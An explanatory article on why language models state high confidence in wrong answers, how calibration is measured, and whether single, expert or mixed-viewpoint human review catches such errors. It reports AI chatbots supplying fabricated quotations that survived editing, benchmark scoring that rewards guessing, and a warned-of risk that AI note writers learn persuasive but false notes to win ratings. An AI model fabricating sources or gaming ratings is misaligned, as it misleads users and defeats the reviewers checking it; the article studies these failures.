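# Overconfidence of language models in wrong answers, and whether review by people of different viewpoints corrects it

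## Confidence, calibration and kinds of human review

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result can be false yet read exactly like the true sentences around it. A model is overconfident when its answers convey more confidence than their accuracy warrants. No method yet removes such errors entirely, so people have to catch them. Their success depends partly on how well the model's confidence indicates its accuracy, and partly on who is checking.

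Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth published in May 2026, contained some quotations that were misattributed or made up. The journalist Kara Swisher told the New York Times that the one attributed to her was inauthentic, according to Schaub, in *New Book on AI Contains Fake AI-Generated Quotes*. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. After five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, 26 quotations were still faulty, writes Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*. By his own account, which is not neutral, the early fabrications were easy to spot because a web link led nowhere or a quotation had no source, but some of the errors that "read cleanly" survived. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes the same distinction between obvious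 hallucinations (a model's inventions) and false answers that sound convincing.

### Four things called confidence

Papers use the word "confidence" for four different quantities, which can differ for the same sentence. There are therefore at least four answers to how confident the model was in the Swisher quotation.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the four option letters, rescales them to add up to 1, and counts the largest as the model's confidence. If the letters A to D get 0.60, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens, the confidence in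 A is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

A free-prose answer has no single token whose probability can serve as a measure of confidence, so researchers use the average probability of all its tokens. This measure is harder to interpret because it partly reflects how fluent the wording is. A true sentence in unusual words can score below a false one in familiar words. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a way to avoid this problem, which is to ask the model separately whether its answer is true and compare the probabilities of the tokens "true" and "false".

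Developers can sometimes see these numbers, but people using a chat window cannot. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for programmers, describes a setting that returns the logarithm of each token's probability (about −0.105 for a probability of 0.9) along with a few likely alternatives. Terranova and colleagues note that developers often lack this access for the leading commercial models.

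Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the number a model gives when asked how confident it is in its answer, as in "B, 85%". It is popular with researchers because it requires no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask for it in several ways. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, ask for one letter and one number from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess among four options. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ask for a probability for every option and rescale the probabilities if they don't add up to 1.

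A model generates a confidence figure such as "85%" the same way it generates any other text, and the figure may not match the model's token probabilities. Users also have to ask for it, which a researcher quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* suggests doing when the question is important.

Agreement among repeated answers is another measure of confidence. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Terranova and colleagues run each question ten times and use the share of the most common answer, so if seven runs give B, the confidence in B is 0.7. When the answers are free prose, a person or another model must also decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains the method's rationale, which is that a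 confident model should give stable answers. The measure can still mislead, because a model can give the same wrong answer in all ten runs.

That leaves tone. "The war ended in 1648" sounds more certain than "I think the war ended around 1648", though both give the same date. Researchers try to put numbers on this difference. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt that scores language from 0.0 (hesitant or non-committal) to 1.0 (leaving no room for doubt). Terranova and colleagues are wary of single values because readers differ over how much certainty a phrase like "probably" conveys. They asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase suggested, and fitted a distribution of probabilities to the replies.

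An ordinary user always sees the tone of a model's answer and can ask it to state its confidence as a number. The user can also check agreement by asking the same question repeatedly in fresh chats, but people usually ask once and get one answer. The user doesn't see the token probabilities. A manuscript page shows only tone, and a fabricated quotation sounds about as confident as text can, because quotation marks present the words as exact, without a hedge.

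### Measuring the match between confidence and accuracy

The same measures apply to all four quantities, once each is a number between 0 and 1. Take *n* answers. Let *pᵢ* be the confidence attached to answer *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when the result is above zero:

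$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \qquad\qquad \text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

A result below zero is underconfidence.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On a graph of accuracy against confidence, a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Calibration has to be measured over many answers, because one wrong answer at 80% confidence proves very little. It is a stricter requirement than having no overconfidence on average. A model that is 20 points too confident on half of its answers and 20 points underconfident on the other half has zero average overconfidence but is badly calibrated.

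Expected calibration error (ECE) picks up what that average hides. Sort the answers into *B* groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignore its sign, and weight it by the share of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*. A score of zero means perfect calibration. Researchers choose the bins themselves, and their choice can change the result. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten equal bins, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence.

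The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

For comparison, putting 50% confidence on every answer always gives a Brier score of 0.25. Guessing at random among four options, with 25% confidence in each guess, gives an average of 0.1875.

Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best strategy is to report the true probability. The algebra is short. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is

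$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on *p*. The second is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so overstating and understating confidence both worsen the score.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The psychological literature calls it metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a much simpler meaning than its name. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

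$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what a coin would achieve.

### Ten answers, seven of them right

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions, and each gets the same seven right. They differ only in the confidence they attach.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
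|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 7 right answers | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A is a simple example of overconfidence. All ten answers fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.70, so ECE and overconfidence are both 0.20. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.25, the same as if it had given every answer 50% confidence. Nearly all of that score comes from the three wrong answers.

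Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help a reviewer decide which answers to check, because every answer has the same score.

Model C has a much worse ECE than B. The seven right answers contribute 0.7 × |1 − 0.9| = 0.07 and the three wrong ones contribute 0.3 × |0 − 0.3| = 0.09, for a total of 0.16. Yet someone with time to check three answers out of ten would check the three at 30% and find every error. With A or B, the same person has to choose at random and will find an average of 0.9 of the three errors. Unlike ECE, the Brier score reflects this difference, because it measures discrimination as well as calibration.

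ECE also depends heavily on how the answers are binned. Putting all ten of Model C's answers into a single bin lowers its ECE from 0.16 to 0.02, because the underconfidence on the right answers cancels most of the overconfidence on the wrong ones.

There is a further reason to care about the difference. Calibration can often be improved after the fact by rescaling the numbers, while discrimination usually takes changes to the model's architecture or training, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains. Take 20 points off everything Model A reports and it becomes Model B: perfect calibration, and still no clue. Turn C's 90% into 100% and its 30% into 0%, and C becomes perfect on every measure. No such rule could rescue A or B, because it would have to turn one number into two. (In practice nobody would fit a rescaling rule to ten answers. It takes many answers whose correctness is already known.)

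An extreme case in Servajean and Servajean (2026), *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, suggests that calibration matters even when discrimination is perfect. In this case, a model gives 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. On the ten questions above, its overconfidence would be about 0.30, worse than Model A's, and a person who saw "99%" would hardly think to check the answer. A computer can still sort these answers correctly by confidence, but a person who takes the numbers at face value will misread them unless someone rescales them first. With zero discrimination, the numbers would not help either of them separate right answers from wrong ones.

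AUROC can also mislead. Suppose a model answers ten history questions at 90% confidence and gets nine right, then answers ten arithmetic questions at 10% and gets one right. Its AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.90, which looks excellent, but within each subject it is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. *System Switch* (2026) separates discrimination between subjects from discrimination within them. Confidence scores like these are good enough for deciding to send all the arithmetic to people, but not for finding the one wrong history answer.

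AUROC is also hard to compare between models, because one model may score higher only because it is better at the task and so has more information on which to base its confidence. To correct for this, Servajean and Servajean use a measure from psychology called meta-d′. For tasks with two possible answers, d′ measures how well the model tells the two apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. A meta-d′ to d′ ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the available information, and a lower ratio means they use only part of it.

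### Who does the checking

Confidence scores are useful only if someone acts on them. Human review takes several forms, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts and how the judgments are combined.

The most common kind of human review is by one person. Servajean and Servajean call this AI-assisted decision-making, in which the system recommends and a human approves, refines or ignores the recommendation. "A human in the loop" usually means this. Every chatbot user is such a reviewer, whether or not they think of themselves as one. Michael and colleagues quote ChatGPT's standing notice to users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." As a confidence signal, the notice resembles Model B because it may well be true but applies equally to every answer. Rosenbaum had several editors, but they were also mostly individual reviewers, since they read one after another rather than comparing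 verdicts.

In a majority vote, several people judge the same statement, and the verdict of more than half of them stands. Every vote counts equally, no matter who casts it.

Mixed-viewpoint review takes into account who cast each vote. A statement passes only if groups of people who usually disagree with each other both accept it. One example is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users rate explanatory notes on posts. Suppose 60 raters belong to one camp and 40 to another, and a statement needs votes from more than half of each. A statement that gets 58 votes from the first camp and 2 from the second has 60 of 100 votes, so it would pass a majority vote but fails under this rule. One that gets 33 from the first camp and 24 from the second has 57 votes and passes under both rules. To apply such a rule, someone has to find out which raters usually disagree, either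 by asking about their views or by looking at how they voted before.

In expert review, reviewers are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. This kind of review overlaps with the others. A radiologist who examines a scan flagged by software is both an expert and a single reviewer, and a panel of experts may take a vote. Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. Editors and proofreaders are professionals at checking text, but Kara Swisher was the expert on what she had said. Rosenbaum texted her to confirm the quotation for the new edition of the book.

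## Four positions on correcting confident errors

False quotations reached print in Rosenbaum's book because chatbots supplied wording that looked exact and several editors then failed to catch the errors. People who study such errors disagree about which failure to tackle first and whose judgment should settle what counts as an error. Their views fall into four rough positions, which overlap a good deal.

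### Repair the model

Some researchers want to fix the model first, since reviewers do badly partly because they have so little information. If a model gave low confidence to the answers it was likely to get wrong, reviewers would know which ones to check. They would also have fewer answers to check if it answered "I don't know" more often.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute much of models' overconfidence to how developers score them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore raises the expected score, by a tenth of a point. Developers use these scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so they end up favoring models that guess.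 In an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the same four researchers compared models to students who bluff in exams, except that models are always being tested, while students later learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school.

OpenAI's own account of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that the tests do not directly cause the false statements. Kalai and colleagues trace those statements to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text but cannot work out facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. They think the scoring explains why the problem persists.

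Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for an error. A question might come with a note that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, so that guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. They want this change in the main benchmarks because they think a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They admit that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so the tests would differ from ordinary use. Sorting every reply into right, wrong or no answer also leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess". And some questions will remain unanswerable however good models become.

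Other researchers try to correct overconfidence using the model's internal computations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) call poor calibration "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They trained a simple formula to estimate how likely a model is to get a question right, using the numbers the model computes internally before it answers. The estimate was informative, but the model's stated confidence depended on a nearly unrelated pattern in those numbers. Their correction pushes the stated confidence on each question towards the internal estimate.

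Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found a small group of model components that raises stated confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. They reduce the group's influence by the same adjustment for every question. This can lower average confidence without showing a reviewer which answers to doubt, like taking 20 points off everything Model A reported in the earlier example.

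Both teams worked with small models and with questions whose answers are easy to check, and Zhao and colleagues write that the full system of confidence estimation "remains an open question". A more basic worry is that a better readout helps only if the model's internal signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a confidence signal inside Google's Gemma 3 27B influenced whether the model declined to answer, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly. This result fits poorly with Miao and Ungar's diagnosis, although the models and questions differed.

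### Let people who disagree decide

Someone who suspects the company behind a chatbot of bias has little reason to trust the chatbot's confidence figures, even if they are well calibrated. Advocates of mixed-viewpoint review would therefore leave the decision to people.

Li, De and colleagues (2025) make this case for Community Notes in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Three of the nine authors work on Community Notes at X, so the paper is partly the designers' case for their own system. The paper describes professional fact-checking as slow, limited in scale and distrusted by large parts of the public. AI could help with speed and scale because it can pick out misleading posts, research them and draft notes much faster than volunteers. But it can't supply the trust, and Li and colleagues want to avoid a new version of top-down fact-checking.

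They would therefore let AI note writers, automated accounts that propose notes, submit to the same pool as human volunteers, while only people rate the notes. A bridging algorithm then selects the notes that raters with a history of disagreement both find helpful. In their view, people trust a note because of who evaluated it, regardless of who drafted it. The scheme also doesn't require a model to detect its own errors, because every note has to pass the same vote.

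Li and colleagues would keep a role for human writers, whom they consider good at covering breaking news and niche subjects and well placed to notice topics that the AI writers neglect. The ratings could also help train the AI. A second model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft, and the AI writer would learn to produce drafts with broad appeal.

Li and colleagues warn that an AI trained to win high ratings might learn to write persuasive but false notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Kalai and colleagues see a similar problem in benchmarks, where models get good at whatever earns the score. Li and colleagues also warn that AI writers could produce more notes than raters can handle or settle into a bland, inoffensive style, and that human volunteers might lose interest. To help raters spot false notes, Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack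 a note while another defends it, with the rater as judge.

### Human review is a weak safeguard

An honest signal and a fair voting rule are of limited use if people don't scrutinize what they are shown. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, give reasons to think they often don't. Psychologists commonly divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the AI outside a person's head, and argue that it can take over from the other two. They call this cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's judgment as their own with very little scrutiny. Using a calculator doesn't count, because the person hands over one task and stays in charge of the reasoning.

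People who accept a chatbot's answer without checking it do so largely to save effort. The answer arrives quickly, reads smoothly and seems authoritative, so working the problem out again looks like a waste of time. Using the AI also raised people's confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments, even when its answers were wrong. This makes review less useful, because a reviewer helps to the extent that they make different mistakes from the AI, and one who accepts its answers unchecked repeats its mistakes. Such a review may even do harm, since it lets everyone else believe that somebody checked.

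In The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Capraro worries about people's readiness to say "I don't know", arguing that it matters because it means recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. In a related experiment that Capraro ran with co-authors, people with AI available were much less willing to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues complain that models seldom answer "I don't know" either, so a false answer can pass from model to person without any expression of doubt.

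Shaw doesn't think surrender is always a mistake, because following the AI makes people more accurate when it is right. He told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that "the key issue is calibration", by which he meant knowing when the AI is helping a person think and when it is doing the thinking. He advises forming an answer first and then using AI to challenge it. Shaw and Nave concede that payment and immediate feedback helped somewhat, and that an unexpected answer from an AI can prompt people to think harder. Shaw points out that these were controlled experiments with structured reasoning tasks. Solving puzzles with a chatbot at hand differs somewhat from the work of an editor or a fact checker.

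### Review works only when designed

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind accept that people rely too much on AI, but treat this as a design problem. They studied how people can check the accuracy of AI-generated sentences when an AI checker already does this better than a typical person. In that setting, replacing all the AI's verdicts with people's would lower accuracy.

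One position is to route cases by confidence, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and having people judge the rest. Confidence here means how often the AI's repeated answers agree. Routing works if people do better than the AI on the cases where it is unsure, which is more likely when people and the AI find different cases hard.

Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and that showing only the search results and the evidence the AI had selected worked better. This complicates the case for repairing the model, because an accurate confidence figure may be most useful for deciding which cases go to people, but may do harm if those people then see it. The team concedes that complementarity, in which people and AI together are more accurate than either alone, is a "moving target", because the same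 assistance stopped helping reviewers as they gained practice.

Routing by confidence doesn't catch confident errors, because the AI's verdict stands without human review whenever its confidence is high. Routing therefore depends on the model's confidence already being reliable, which is what Kalai and the researchers working on model internals are trying to achieve.

The professional fact checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) thought community notes suitable for quick corrections and low-stakes claims, but wanted experts to investigate high-stakes ones. They were happy for AI to summarize and help with drafting, but many did not want it to publish notes without human oversight. They have an obvious interest in the question, since Meta has moved away from professional fact-checking towards community notes in the United States, but they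 conceded that they struggle with the volume of false information. They complained that waiting for consensus delays Community Notes and, on polarizing topics, can keep them from appearing at all.

Sorting verdicts by confidence can give the opposite result from sorting them by stakes. If an AI checker is very confident that a medicine is safe for children, the verdict stands under the DeepMind team's rule, but the fact checkers would want an expert to review it because a mistake could harm a child.

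### Where the positions meet and where they part

These positions are largely compatible. Developers could reward models for admitting uncertainty, and a platform could use the resulting confidence scores to decide which drafts need human review. A mixed panel could then judge those drafts from the evidence alone, with experts taking the high-stakes claims. Shaw's advice that people answer first and consult the AI afterwards is also a design rule.

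But time and money are limited, and the positions differ in what they would have done for Rosenbaum. A repaired model might have shown a warning that it had no source for Swisher's words. In a designed review, somebody would have looked for the source or asked Swisher. Shaw and Nave's findings suggest that another editor reading the same smooth text would have added little. A panel of political opponents would probably not have helped either, because what Swisher said is not a matter of viewpoint. Such a panel is more useful when a statement looks fair to one side and slanted to the other.

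The disagreements come down to seven questions, most of which evidence can at least partly answer:

1. How overconfident are current models when they are wrong? The worse the problem, the more errors slip through when people see only the low-confidence cases.
2. Can training remove the overconfidence? If better scoring or a correction to the model's internals is enough, the other three positions matter much less.
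3. Does a single reviewer notice a confident error? Shaw and Nave expect that many won't. Jain and colleagues think it depends on what the reviewer sees.
4. When do people and AI together verify better than the AI alone? As AI checkers improve, there may be fewer cases in which people add anything.
5. What do differences of viewpoint add? An ordinary majority vote can already cancel out some individual mistakes, so supporters of mixed-viewpoint review have to show a further gain.
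6. How does mixed-viewpoint review work in practice when AI writes the notes? Li and colleagues hope for speed and scale, but they also fear that raters will not keep up.
7. Does agreement across viewpoints show that a note is true? Raters from opposing camps might agree because the evidence is good, or because they all deferred to the same fluent draft.

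## How overconfident current models are when they are wrong

A model's overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so an average means little unless you know what the questions were. The broadest recent average comes from Michael and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

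All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are among them), so the exact figures are out of date. The pattern across the six sets is more useful. These are the published results averaged over the eleven models, with the gaps taken before rounding:

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
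| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| Multiple-choice science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT | 82% | 94% | −12 |

Weighting the six sets equally gives about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. These levels change with the weighting, but the gap between them stays at 7 to 9 points. No model got more than about 86% of the true-or-false trivia questions right, which could mean that some of the official answers are wrong or debatable, and this may explain part of the gap on those questions.

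These averages include both right and wrong answers, and a reviewer cares mostly about the wrong ones. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles, and its confidence averaged 86% across all of them. Even if its confidence was 100% on every right answer, it must have averaged at least 77% on the wrong ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with the supplied answers, 52% of which were right. Michael and colleagues told each model that these answers were its own and asked how likely each was to be right. Sonnet 4 gave 96% on average, so its average for the wrong answers must have been at least 91%. OpenAI's o3 gave the same set of answers 54% on average.

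### The hard-easy effect

People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues found it in the models. The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Harder questions directly lower accuracy, but confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, so it falls less.

A model's accuracy and confidence might both average 75% across tests, with its confidence changing half as much as its accuracy from one test to another. On an easy test where it gets 95% right, its average confidence would be 85%, making it 10 points underconfident. On a hard test where it gets 35% right, its average confidence would be 55%, making it 20 points overconfident, even though it isn't overconfident in general.

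If that is right, some of the 9-point average reflects the choice of hard tests. Michael and colleagues accept this but think it doesn't fully explain the average, because a model can lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

A logic puzzle differs from a trivia question in many ways besides difficulty, so they built a test, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability for any guess. For a guess *g* and a margin of *r* years, it is

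$$P = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i \, q_i$$

where *Sᵢ* is the chance that the person survives to age *i*, and *qᵢ* is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. Nobody can reliably guess a death to within a year, and the question itself makes this plain.

The models' confidence fell as the margin narrowed, but by much less than the true probability did. Their average stated confidence was 80.5% with a 20-year margin, where the true probability was 92.0%, and 34.2% with a one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%.

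Overconfidence differed greatly between two kinds of model. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps at length before answering, stated an average confidence of 53.5%, against an accuracy of 54.2%. Ordinary chat models stated 66.5%, against 52.8%. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grows as the best achievable score falls. If confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all, overconfidence should grow by about one point for each point the best achievable score falls, a slope of 1. The slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so its confidence must have been much the same whether the margin was one year or twenty.

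The life tables are public, and some models had apparently memorized them. An AI judge found clear signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But it found them in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers, and that model's slope was still only 0.18. So memorization can't be the only reason the reasoning models did better.

### The best newer models erred toward doubt

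ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, covers newer models. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers keep private so that models can't train on them. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning and a quarter test precise arithmetic. The rest ask for particular words from well-known texts, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered each question three times.

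Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and would have improved to 0.25 by stating 50% confidence in every answer. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating the correct chance of being right.

Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. It got 24% of the answers wrong, and its Brier score was 0.103. Even if the wrong answers accounted for that entire score, its average confidence in them could be at most √(0.103/0.24), or about 66%. That is still high for a wrong answer, but well below GPT-4o's 77% or more on the logic puzzles. The tests differ, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

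Newer models are not always better calibrated. Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, scored worse than Google's older Gemini 2.5 models. Size predicted calibration better than release date did, since the larger model in each generation had the better Brier score.

One human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and a minute per question, and got a Brier score of 0.105 with 70.5% of the answers right. One person's result is very weak evidence about people in general, and the 0.002 difference between this score and the best models' scores is smaller than those models' variation between runs.

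Some of the underconfidence may come from the questions. On the supposedly unknowable ones, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. The human tester got 28%, close to chance. The wrong options may have contained hints that the models picked up.

### A task on which confidence carried no useful signal

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) reports a much worse result from October 2026. Three community-college students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had handwritten short answers to an exam question about happiness. Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and to say how confident they were. Lee deliberately chose misleading answers. The 17-year-old's was the most formal and hedged, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets.

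The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the most basic version of the task, where random guessing gets a third of the answers right. The correlations between confidence and correctness pool results from four versions. A correlation of 1 would mean confidence rises perfectly with correctness, and a negative correlation means the model was more confident when it was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
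|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Claude Fable 5 was the only model whose confidence rose detectably with correctness, and the relationship was weak. DeepSeek V4's average confidence in its wrong answers must have been at least 84%. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no overconfidence, but its confidence didn't help identify its errors, much like Model B in the earlier example. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, a reviewer looking for errors would have done worse by checking the least confident answers first than by picking answers at random.

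Asking a model to explain its answers afterwards doesn't seem to help much either. When Lee revealed the true ages, 68 of DeepSeek V4's 114 explanations mentioned stereotyping, far more than for any other model, although DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate of the six.

All of the more than 3,200 scored answers concern the same three texts. The correlations mostly show whether a model was more confident about the texts it tended to get right, and three texts are too few to show whether the same holds for other material. Lee calls the work a case study and warns against treating its numbers as general rates. The study did not compare the models with people, who might also do badly on this task.

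### Why the results differ

The choice of task probably explains most of the disagreement. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, but the prompt shows how hard each question is, since a margin of 20 years is obviously easier than a margin of one year. Lee's texts had no such clue, and the features that made a model confident, such as formal phrasing that seemed adult, also misled it. Confidence can therefore indicate which kinds of question are hard but still fail to identify the errors on trick questions that all look alike.

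The way researchers ask for confidence also matters, because a model can sound much less sure just because the question mentions the alternatives. In one version of Lee's task, models spread 100% across the three possible writers instead of giving one number. The spread Lee reports implies that DeepSeek V4 put at most about 73% on its top choice, down from the 88% it stated as a single number, and that GPT-4o put at most about 62%, down from 86%.

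Token probabilities, another measure of confidence, tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly worse calibrated in the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare the two. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models had already reasoned to an answer in writing, which made that answer's letter very likely to come next.

Expressions of doubt and refusals are also hard to score. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which are arguably the replies a reviewer would most like to see. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess at 25%. OpenAI's models and the older Gemini models often refused to quote from copyrighted books. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions, so its Brier score of 0.133 partly reflects refusals over copyright.

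### Models of late 2026

The most widely used figures for the newest models measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. They come from a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the live results page for the current version, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to guess. A model can therefore have a high hallucination rate even if it answers few questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in late 2026, got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. So it got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or partly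 answered, which makes its hallucination rate 12/21, or about 57%.

| Model | When | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | late 2026 | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The September figures are from an earlier version of the test, and Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Models seldom got those questions wrong, so removing them should lower accuracy more than it changes the hallucination rate. The apparent rise in the hallucination rate from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore be partly real.

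Most of the leading models still answer wrongly more often than they admit ignorance or give a partial answer. Gemini 4 is the main exception, at least at the settings that produced the 4% rate. A low rate is impressive only if accuracy is also high, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably doesn't know most of the answers, has the third-lowest rate on the page, at 8%.

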